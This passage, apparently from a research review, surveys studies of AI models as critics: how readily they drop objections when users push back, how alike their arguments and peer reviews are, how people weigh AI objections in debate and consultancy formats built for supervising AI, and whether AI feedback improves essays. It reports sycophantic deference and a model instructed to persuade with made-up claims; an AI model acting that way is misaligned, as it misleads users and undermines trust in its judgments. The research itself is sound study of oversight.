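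Users can learn very little from getting a critic like this to back down. Suppose half of its objections are sound and the user answers each one by simply asserting the opposite. Out of 100 sound objections the model drops 76, and out of 100 unsound ones it drops 93. Of the 169 dropped objections, 45% are sound, close to the 50% among all its objections. The 31 objections it keeps are better evidence, since 24 of them are sound.

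The user is also poorly placed to correct for this. In the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people were stricter with an argument when they thought someone else had made it. A writer defending her own draft is therefore likely to be too easy on her reply to an objection, and a model that gives way doesn't correct for her leniency. Nemeth thought that a dissenter might have to persist to make others think, and a model that apologises and agrees after one reply doesn't persist.

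These numbers call for some caution. Someone who writes "The answer should be C" in a multiple-choice quiz may well have the answer key, so deferring to them is sometimes reasonable. Other models wrote the longer rebuttals, and the researchers wrote the short ones from templates, so none came from real users defending a draft. Newer models may also defer less often.

Better presentation alone can also raise the scores that AI reviewers give a paper. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model some conference papers and their AI reviews, and had it rewrite the papers without changing the science. Scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better score, but a user who revises until the model stops objecting may only be improving the style.

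### How varied model arguments are

The main evidence that models make the same arguments as each other comes from *Argument Collapse*, in which Kim and colleagues compared human and AI essays. The human essays came from 195 *New York Times* debates, each with several invited writers, and 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models from different companies (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) wrote essays on the same questions. Another language model then extracted each essay's main argument and labeled which arguments substantially overlapped. Its labels matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time.

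The researchers compared the essays by their unique rate, or share of unrepeated arguments, which they calculated for a random sample of m arguments from a set of n:

U = (1/n) × the sum, over every argument i, of C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

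If two of five arguments match each other, the other three always count as unique, so each scores 1. In a sample of all five, the two matching arguments always appear together and each scores 0, so the unique rate is 3/5, or 0.6. In a sample of three, each matching argument appears with two of the other four. Three of the six possible pairs leave out its match, so it scores 0.5. The unique rate is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 0.8.

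In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models and two of the nine human writers argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. The other human writers discussed subjects such as the religious meaning of purification and advertising campaigns that play on social anxiety. In the *Boston Review*, where the essays are longer, the shares of unique arguments were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models.

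The gap probably overstates how much more varied ordinary people are, because newspaper editors choose contributors to a debate partly so that they will say different things, and nobody chose the five models for that reason. The 3.4% figure also hides any variety within a model's own answers, because the researchers picked one argument to represent the several essays each model wrote. The figure shows that the five models tend to favour the same argument, but each may still be able to produce others.

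Models produce more varied arguments when asked to. Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, and the unique rates rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But each model still found only 50% (Claude) to 55% (Gemini) of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. The five models together found 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Many of the models' additional arguments matched nothing that a human writer had said. The study did not measure quality, so some of these may be good.

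The models' supporting points were also alike. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often gave general principles and hedged recommendations.

Training may encourage language models to stay with familiar arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences. When one essay's main argument was common and the other's was rare, all six tended to favour the common one, usually in 60% to 75% of debates. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, so training could pass on this preference.

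Chatbot answers to factual questions are also narrower than the alternatives. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics and split the responses into 70 million claims. They measured variety as the effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's (e raised to the power of the entropy). Four equally common claims have an effective number of 4, but if one makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the number falls to about 2.6.

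The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) found that every model produced less varied claims than the top results of a Google search. The gap was at least 18.7% even for GPT-5, the most varied of the models. The comparison is demanding because it sets a single chatbot against a page of results by many authors. In most model families, newer versions gave more varied claims than older ones, and giving a model web pages to draw on increased the variety further. However, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that when a question had many valid answers, leading models often repeated a small standard selection of them.

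### Whether critics raise the same objections

None of these studies asked a model to criticise anything, so we can only infer what they imply about AI critique. An objection to Marta's position is an argument for the other side, so a model that tends to give the same main argument about free buses may well tend to give the same main objection to them. But a critic also reads the draft, and different drafts have different faults. Reviews of scientific papers allow a more direct test.

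Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers and checked how often both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs matched when both reviewers were human, and 21% when both were AI models. Some of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms each compared with nearly nine in the human ones. When two reviews have a given proportion of their points in common, a higher share of the possible pairs will match if the reviews are short. That could account for roughly a factor of two, which leaves a threefold difference.

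An AI reviewer and a human reviewer matched in only 5% of pairs. One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, while a second human reviewer covered 26%. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. Adding one AI critic to a group of people therefore seems to widen the range of objections, but replacing the people with several AI critics would narrow it, since three models together covered 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

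This is harder to reconcile with Litvak's finding that different models caught different errors. The length of the lists may again partly explain the difference. Litvak's systems had no limit on comments, and some made dozens on each paper, while Kim, Yoon and colleagues allowed five. The objections that different models put first may overlap more than all the objections they can find. If so, users who ask for the three strongest objections will get more similar answers than users who ask for thirty.

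Models also reuse phrases across reviews of different papers. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 papers on a wide range of subjects. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and GPT's most common phrase appeared in its reviews of 13.3%. No phrase in the human reviews reached 1%. A question that suits any paper can still be a good one, but it doesn't show that the critic has found anything specific to that paper.

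*ScholarPeer*, a 2026 paper on a reviewing system of the same name, suggests that how much a critic's reviews vary depends heavily on how developers build it. On *ScholarPeer*'s measure of how much reviews of a paper differ, human committees scored 0.43. Models trained to write reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02, which means they produced almost the same review every time. The ScholarPeer system, which divides the work among several agents and searches the literature, scored 0.31.

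These results come from reviews that researchers generated for their studies. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for the same effect in reviews that conferences and journals had received. He defines the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review lists six problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 17%. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one.

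Gusev then used software that detects machine-written text. For the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two reviews that the software flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar style explains little of this difference. When he had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their content, their overlap rose by less than one percentage point. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with high detector scores did not overlap more.

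This is still a correlation, and reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't in other ways, perhaps by spending less time on each paper. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Either reviewers have begun to raise more of the same points for some other reason, or many use AI in ways the detector misses. The loss so far is modest, at about one criticism in twenty. Three reviews of an ICLR paper raised 19.9 distinct problems on average in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027.

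### What models criticise

A critic can also narrow a discussion by focusing on some kinds of fault and neglecting others. Abdulhai and colleagues, whose essay experiments showed how models change an author's meaning, also studied reviews for ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21% of those reviews as AI-generated. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers with at least one wholly human review and one wholly AI-generated review, and used a language model to sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories.

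Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI to list a lack of clarity as a weakness, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. Because each paper had a review of each kind, differences between the papers can't explain these gaps. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a similar pattern across a range of models. Nearly all of them criticised clarity less than human reviewers did, and several criticised reproducibility more.

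Human and AI reviews differ more in emphasis than in the kinds of objections they raise. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses identified in both and found several major themes in common. The AI reviews more often criticized weak comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviews more often criticized missing analysis of computing costs. That last result is in tension with the finding that AI-generated reviews say more about scalability, so the details probably depend on the models, the papers and how researchers define the categories. In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), prompting models to review as experts made their criticism more systematic but not consistently more like that of human reviewers.

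For a writer like Marta, the lack of feedback on clarity may matter most. A human reader who gets lost in her second paragraph will complain about it, while a model can usually infer what she meant and criticize her evidence instead.

AI-generated reviews were also slightly more generous. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their abstract that these reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages they report are 4.43 for AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.3. The gap was far larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review ICLR papers with no human involved. GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. Perhaps reviewers who let a model write the text still choose the score themselves.

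## How people weigh an AI objection, alone or in a debate

Kim and Khashabi found that language models often drop a sound objection when a user disputes it. People also yield to models' objections, which can make them more or less accurate. The effect depends on how many people were right at the start and how much more readily they yield to sound objections than to unsound ones.

### A critic that opposes everyone

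Suppose that a share a of a group answers a two-option question correctly, and that a devil's advocate then argues against whatever each person chose. People who were wrong hear a case for the right answer, and people who were right hear a case for the wrong one. Let h be the chance that someone yields to an objection that is right, and f the chance that someone yields to one that is wrong. The critic corrects (1 − a)h of the group and misleads af of it, so accuracy changes by:

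(1 − a)h − af

Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims provides measured values for all three. In 223 of their consultancy sessions, the AI consultant argued against the answer the judge had just given. The judge had been right in 140 of these, so a is 0.628. Judges gave up a wrong answer 74.7% of the time (h) and a right answer 50.7% of the time (f). The change is 0.372 × 0.747 − 0.628 × 0.507 = 0.278 − 0.318, a fall of about 4 percentage points.

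Accuracy in those sessions did fall by about 4 points, from 62.8% to 58.7%. The match is expected, because the formula only counts who moved in which direction, but it shows where the loss came from. The judges could tell good objections from bad ones to some extent, since they yielded to the good ones about one and a half times as often. Their accuracy still fell because they met 140 bad objections and only 83 good ones.

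The critic neither helps nor harms when (1 − a)h = af, or a = h/(h + f). With these values, a is 0.747/1.254, or about 0.60. Such a critic would help a group if fewer than about 60% of its members start out right, and harm it if more do. If 80% start out right, the critic would help only if people yielded to sound objections more than four times as often as to unsound ones.

People are sometimes even worse than these judges at telling correct AI arguments from incorrect ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. In the last discussion, the model always argued against the student's first answer. Students adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, a difference small enough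 to be due to chance. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. At those rates of switching, it would have stayed the same if it had started at 48%.

These students were unusually easy to persuade because, for the last discussion, the researchers picked a question on which each student had little confidence (21% on average). They also told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have these instructions when a user asks it for objections, though asking for "the strongest case against my view" comes fairly close to giving them.

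### A critic that sometimes approves

Marta's model could have rated her argument for free buses as sound. If a critic objects to a share s of wrong answers and a share t of right ones, the change in accuracy becomes (1 − a)sh − atf.

Suppose that a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones (invented values for s and t), and that people respond to it as the COVID-19 judges did. The change is then 0.372 × 0.8 × 0.747 − 0.628 × 0.2 × 0.507, a gain of about 16 points instead of a loss of 4, and the break-even point rises from 60% to about 85%. People might take objections more seriously from a critic that sometimes approves, which would raise both h and f.

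AI advice is often selective in this way because the system is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. The AI contradicted a wrong human answer in 21% of cases and a right one in 13%. People accepted 34% of the sound contradictions and 20% of the unsound ones, which implies a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points in accuracy (0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20).

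Those acceptance rates are less than half those of the COVID-19 judges. Most of the systems in the ten datasets only gave a recommendation, while the consultant argued its case over three rounds and answered questions. Some of the people in the datasets were also specialists, such as dermatologists, who had good reason to trust their own judgment. If the arguing caused the difference, it makes people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not the advice is right.

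The scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues judged most AI criticisms to be correct, but they rated criticism of any part of a paper. We can't put that accuracy directly into the formula, because it doesn't measure how often a model objects to conclusions that are wrong.

### Where debate and consultancy came from

AI safety researchers developed both formats to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers later added consultancy as a comparison, to show what happens when there is no opponent to expose a lie.

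Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates failed to help people with hard reading-comprehension questions in 2022. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge, and Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with stronger models in 2024. Debaters who can read a hidden text can answer a false claim by quoting the passage that contradicts it, so the judge gains facts as well as arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges in 2024 and found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

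### Judging claims about COVID-19

To find judges with strong opinions, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

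In each session, a judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. Then GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant with a randomly assigned side. It could cite web sources, some reliable and some not, and the judges had to rely on what it told them. Judges could ask questions in every round and answered again at the end.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Accuracy barely changed in consultancy, so the score worsened mostly because judges became more confident in answers that were no more likely to be right.

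In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate did better than consultancy because judges abandoned fewer of their right first answers, 15% after debate compared with 31% after consultancy. They corrected their wrong first answers at about the same rate, 45% after debate and 46% after consultancy.

This was clearest among judges with mainstream views. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions with either format, but from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and only 8.6% of debate sessions. Their accuracy therefore fell from 63.4% to about 56% with consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate. Sceptics improved with both formats, from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy and from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate. The difference between their two final scores could be chance.

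The paper's abstract reports that debate benefited mainstream judges by 15.2 points and sceptics by 4.7. These figures compare final scores after a debate with final scores after a lone AI consultant, not with scores beforehand. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to the consultant. When it argued against a right answer, mainstream judges gave the answer up 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also slower to trust an AI that contradicts them, but the study didn't test this.

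### What a defender adds to a critic

The overall figures for consultancy combine sessions in which the consultant argued for the judge's own answer, about half of the total, with sessions in which it disagreed. Only 19% of judges who were wrong corrected themselves after the consultant had agreed with them. For someone thinking of asking an AI for objections, the sessions in which the consultant disagreed are the better comparison with debate. The consultant acted as a critic in those sessions, and a debate adds a second model to defend the judge's first answer.

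The defender made judges less likely to yield to objections, especially unsound ones. Judges gave up wrong answers 75% of the time when they faced the critic alone and 45% of the time in a debate. For right answers, the rates were 51% and 15%. Among 100 people, 63 of whom start out right, the critic alone would correct about 28 and mislead about 32, while a debate would correct about 17 and mislead about 10.

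At these rates, debate gives better results than a lone critic only when more than about 46% of a group starts with the right answer. This assumes that the rates would stay the same in groups with a different starting accuracy, which nobody has tested. The estimate still suggests that a lone critic is better for questions most people get wrong, such as those about common misconceptions.

The researchers did not assign judges to the two formats at random, which weakens the comparison. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Both formats started at similar levels of accuracy, so these judges were no better informed about the claims. But careful people with some practice may be harder to talk out of a right answer, and debate did better on that measure. The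 statistical test for these harmful reversals also treats every session as independent, although each judge took part in several.

### Judging unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving each person a single session. Their five experiments, published in October 2026, had 507 participants. Of these, 92 read a debate and then judged the statements debated, and 80 questioned a consultant. The topics included supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and the debaters had no hidden text.

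The researchers first asked each participant to choose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. To balance right and wrong beliefs, they randomly dropped some people from the larger side. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. People with a wrong general belief tended to get the specific question wrong too.

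Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the debate judges and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the consultancy judges. The debate judges started 10 points lower because each format had different participants. Judges whose general belief was right started at about 61% in both groups. Those whose general belief was wrong started at 20% in the debate group (45 judges) and 37.5% in the consultancy group (32 judges), and they made up a larger share of the debate group. With so few judges, the gap may well be due to chance.

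Whether or not the gap in starting scores was due to chance, it makes debate look better, because a group that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct. By the formula, if the debate judges had started at 51.3% and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have gained roughly 12 points instead of 16. If the consultancy judges had started at 41.3%, again with the same rates, they would have gained roughly 6 points instead of losing 2.5. Even if the two formats were equally good, a gap the size of the one between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, would occur about a quarter of the time.

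What makes the result more convincing is that it has the same pattern as the COVID-19 experiment:

| Experiment and format | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 48% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 77% |

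In both experiments, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy but led judges to abandon far fewer right answers. The second experiment used a different model, different subjects and judges with no practice, so selecting thoughtful judges probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The effect rests on small numbers, though, with 4 of 38 debate judges abandoning a right answer, compared with 18 of 41 consultancy judges. The formats also differed in more than the number of sides, since debate judges read a finished transcript while consultancy judges typed questions to a live model.

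Consultancy again made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy and from 58% to 68% after debate. Confidence after a debate was at least a sign of accuracy. Among everyone who had read a debate on the statements they were judging, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

A debate may also help with questions it didn't cover. Another 89 participants read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same subject. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but an improvement that size could easily be due to chance.

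### Combining several judges

To see whether groups would do better, Carro and colleagues sorted the answers of people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score of any method they tried with people.

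Some of the gain of nearly 20 points comes from counting votes. Individuals in the experiments that supplied these answers gained 11 points, going from 48% to 59%. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 63% of the time. When people are usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often, so voting lowered the starting score as well as raising the final one. The members of the voting groups also never met. When people did discuss a debate afterwards, with or without AI participants, their accuracy hardly changed and their confidence went up.

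Discussion did more harm in panels made up entirely of AI models. The researchers formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed some copies to hold a mistaken general belief, and had them discuss a debate. In panels of three, copies in the minority with the right answer dropped it 25.8% of the time, while copies in the minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Yet the minorities with the right answer had reported slightly more confidence.

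In panels that mixed models from different companies and gave each a different persona, the pattern reversed, and members with a wrong minority answer were more likely to switch than those with a right one. The reversal was clear only in panels of seven, and the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the personas caused it. People don't necessarily behave like the uniform panels. In the hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, a single member who favoured the right candidate usually helped the group choose that candidate.

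### Reading the case for both answers

Unlike a consultant assigned a side, a model in ordinary use normally argues for the answer it rates as most likely, and users know that it is right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can catch the errors of such a model.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with an OpenAI model and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, would get exactly three of the four right. Half of the participants also read two arguments by a model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

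The people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer than those who didn't. The average shifts were 1.07 and 1.60 in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For someone who began at 50%, the smaller shift would mean ending at 74% and the larger one at 83%.

That restraint helped when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, it made no clear difference. Final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for the rest. Those who read both had slightly worse Brier scores, because the model was usually right and they had less confidence in it.

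Across all participants, accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better to copy its answers. They moved about twice as far towards its answer when it was right as when it was wrong, so they weren't following it blindly. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had got it wrong beforehand. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

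Seeing AI systems disagree may be enough to make people more careful. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted three AI advisers. When the advisers disagreed, people changed their answers less often and kept more of their correct first answers than when all three agreed. Some of debate's protective effect probably also comes from seeing the disagreement, whatever the debaters say.

The second study tested critical questions instead of arguments. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with access to GPT-4's answer and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to investigate when checking its answer. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Compared with people who had no list, those with one moved less towards GPT-4's answer when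 it was right and just as far when it was wrong. Experts thought that only about 40% of the listed questions would have been useful, so better questions might have helped.

After looking for evidence online, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that finding support for any one of the model's claims may have made its conclusion seem more credible. If so, telling users to check an AI objection for themselves won't reliably protect them from a bad one.

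### When caution pays

If an adviser is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, a person who always agrees will also be right 75% of the time. To do better, she must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which she rejects right advice, because right advice is three times as common. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, she must reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right advice.

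People seem to have only a limited ability to tell right AI advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected 28% of its right advice (20.8% of all trials) and 39% of its wrong advice (9.7% of all trials). Because the AI was usually right, their overrides lost more than twice as many right answers as they gained. Changing the interface affected how often people followed the AI but didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes.

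In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had already given a wrong answer accepted the AI's right answer only 34% of the time. Other people, who judged the same cases without seeing the AI's answer, chose the right answer 71% of the time. This suggests that many people missed the right answer because they had already committed themselves to a wrong one. The same reluctance to change their answers helped them when the AI was wrong. They kept 80% of their right answers, while only 47% of the independent judges chose the right answer in those cases.

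Experiments with consultancy make caution look better than it would with a typical adviser. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time by design, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 50% of the time. With a more accurate adviser, the advantage of debate might disappear. As an illustration, if the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment had been right 70% of the time and judges had responded to it in the same way, their final accuracy would have been about 70%, the same as after debate. This assumes that the consultant's errors were unrelated to the judges' own.

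In a related criticism of research on debate, Recchia and colleagues argue that methods for supervising AI should have to beat an adviser that chooses its own side. In 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which a method had done so with human judges and a leading model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't make that comparison, because their consultant was also assigned a side.

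How cautious people should be about an AI's objection depends on how reliable the AI is, so they need some way to find that out. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned after each discussion whether their final answer was right. A model that had been right in the first four discussions persuaded them 95% of the time in the fifth, compared with 61% for a model that had been wrong in all four. Students seem to have learned only partly from the feedback, since 61% is high for a model that had been wrong every time.

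When the researchers repeated the experiment without telling people the answers, a good record no longer made the model more persuasive. Across the experiments without feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Most people who ask a chatbot to criticise a plan or an essay don't learn the right answer either. Marta may never find out whether more frequent buses would have helped poor residents more than free ones, and moral and political questions may have no answer to check.

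## Whether AI feedback improves written arguments

In the experiments on debate and consultancy, people could only keep their answer or switch to the other one. A writer who receives an objection has more options, including several that don't change her conclusion. Whether her argument improves depends on which option she chooses and how well she carries it out.

### What a writer can do with an objection

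Suppose Marta writes in a draft, "The city should make buses free. Many poor residents can't get to jobs at the industrial park, and a monthly pass costs $60." A model generates the objection that the last bus leaves the park at 7 p.m., but the late shift ends at 10.

Marta first has to understand the objection. If she takes it as a complaint about unpunctual buses, she will answer a point that nobody made. Then she has to judge whether it is relevant. Unlike the earlier objection about traffic, this one is relevant, because she assumes that fares are what keep people from these jobs, and a free bus is no use to a worker if it has stopped running. Finally, she has to respond:

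| Response | What Marta writes | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the objection | "Four in five jobs at the park are on the day shift, when buses run every 15 minutes." | Stronger, if the figures are right |
| Concede it | "Free buses won't help the late shift, but they would help day workers who can't afford a pass." | A narrower claim with better support |
| Change the thesis | "The city should run buses until 11 p.m. before it spends anything on free fares." | A new conclusion, which needs its own support |
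| Mention it and move on | "Some people say the buses stop too early, but free buses would still open these jobs to everyone." | No better than before |

The last response is cosmetic because it briefly acknowledges the objection and then repeats the original claim. A grader checking whether the essay addresses a counterargument might still give Marta credit for it. She could also raise her mark just by polishing her wording. "Eliminating fares would substantially expand access to employment" sounds more professional than her own sentence but adds no evidence.

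Researchers can ask writers whether feedback was helpful, have raters score the revised text, or check whether the reasons now support the conclusion. These methods can give different results. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025), students called a model's comments on their argumentation essays mostly useful and accurate. But they received the comments only at the end of the semester, so we can't tell from their approval whether the comments would have improved their essays.

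### How often writers revise

Reviewers at scientific conferences also have to argue a case. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI feedback on reviews for the conference ICLR 2025, which received almost 45,000 of them. The researchers selected half of the reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which sent reviewers private comments about an hour after they posted a review. Most of the comments were requests to make a vague criticism more specific. Others pointed to parts of the paper that already answered the reviewer's question, or flagged unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

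Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average and adopted about two-thirds of the comments. Across all reviews selected for feedback, including those that nobody changed, reviews grew on average by only 14 more words than those in the control group.

Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues picked reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so this figure applies only to reviewers who followed most of the advice. Nobody rated the reviews that the control group revised unprompted, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The trial also had no group that received comments from people.

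Some revisions changed the substance of a criticism. One reviewer had complained that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption, and the system's feedback included a question about why that was a problem. The reviewer then pointed to two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption, and recast the complaint as a suggestion for future work. Another reviewer pasted two questions from the system's comment into the review, which also counts as adopting the feedback.

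Few reviewers edited a score during the review period (8.1% in the feedback group and 7.5% in the control group), and the average change in scores was about the same in both groups. The feedback seems to have helped reviewers explain their judgments without changing those judgments, which is roughly what its designers intended.

Students often don't use AI feedback, even when a teacher has asked them to revise. *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, by Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci, describes a 2025 study of 14,236 secondary students in which 48% changed nothing. In another study, of 937 students, 20% changed nothing, 47% revised their text without improving it, and only a third improved it.

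Bühler and colleagues also analysed a year of voluntary use of a German feedback website. Users resubmitted only about 15% of the texts. The resubmitted texts scored slightly higher than the originals (r = 0.17, usually considered a small effect), but there was no comparison group. The weakest texts gained the most, which could be partly a statistical artefact, since a text with an unusually low first score tends to score higher the second time anyway.

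### Trials with argumentative essays

Many of these trials report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 58% of the other group when d is 0.2, about 69% when it is 0.5, and about 79% when it is 0.8.

AI comments help compared with no comments. In 2024, *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* reported an experiment in which 459 secondary students revised an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. Those who received GPT-3.5 comments improved slightly more than those who received none (d = 0.19). Bühler and colleagues describe a later trial of 1,102 university students in Hong Kong, which also found larger gains with ChatGPT feedback than with none (r = 0.21).

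In *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026) compared AI feedback with self-assessment prompts among 801 secondary students. AI feedback helped the weaker writers most, while the prompts helped the stronger ones most. People who can already find the flaws in their own arguments may therefore gain less from an AI critic.

In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) compared AI feedback with human feedback. Ninety students at the University of Zurich wrote an assignment applying course concepts to a fictional school. The researchers randomly assigned each student comments from a teacher, a fellow student or a custom version of GPT-4 that had the course materials. All the comments followed the same template, and students didn't know which source theirs came from.

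Students rated the model's feedback as fairer than the teachers' (8.5 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale, d = 0.68). But the teachers' feedback led to better argumentation in the revised assignments, with an average score of 3.04 out of 4 compared with 2.59 for the model's, after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts (d = 0.82). Students across all three groups had averaged 2.56 before revising, so the model's comments seem to have barely improved argumentation. Revisions based on fellow students' comments scored between the two, but the study was too small to distinguish them from either.

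Students' opinions of the feedback alone would have made GPT-4 look like a better critic than the teachers. The teachers may have raised problems that were harder to accept but more important to fix. Students with a more constructive attitude to feedback gained the most from the teachers' comments, which fits this explanation. However, each group had only about 30 students, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the argumentation score combined the soundness of the argument with academic writing style.

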